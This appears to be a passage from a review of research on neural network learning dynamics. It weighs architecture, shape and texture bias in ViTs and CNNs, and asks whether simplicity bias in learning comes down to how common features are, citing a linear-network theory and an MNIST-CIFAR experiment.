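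It is unclear how much of the difference comes from architecture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) avoids comparing the two families because its ViTs were trained with images mixed together, while its CNNs were trained with only random crops. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the texture bias of CNNs. A ViT that relies more on shape at the end of training could have started by relying on texture, shape or both.

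### Simple patterns or common ones

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the study of training, that networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are unusually common in their training data. Patterns that low-order statistics and low frequencies can describe may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. They also point out that spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias are separate ideas, and that neither is a more general version of the other.

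Saxe and colleagues' theory fits this suggestion well. In a linear network, no distinction is more complex than any other, and the order in which distinctions are learned depends on their strength, which grows with the number of examples and properties they affect. If the same holds for a ViT, it would learn "green" early because green covers large parts of many photographs. It might learn a rare colour, such as turquoise, after a common object, such as a face. The results from the ResNet50 in which complex features became available later can't settle the matter, because common features may also be easier to read from its layers.

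Experiments with artificial data can separate the two explanations. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, every picture combined a handwritten digit (the simple feature) with a CIFAR-10 photograph (the complex one), so both features were equally common. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. Their AUC fell to about 0.5 when the researchers randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they randomised the complex features.

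Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks in those tests. The tests didn't include ViTs, and they measured which feature a trained network relied on, not when it learned each one. In ordinary photographs, "green" is both simpler and more common than "Granny Smith", so either explanation would predict that a network learns the colour first.
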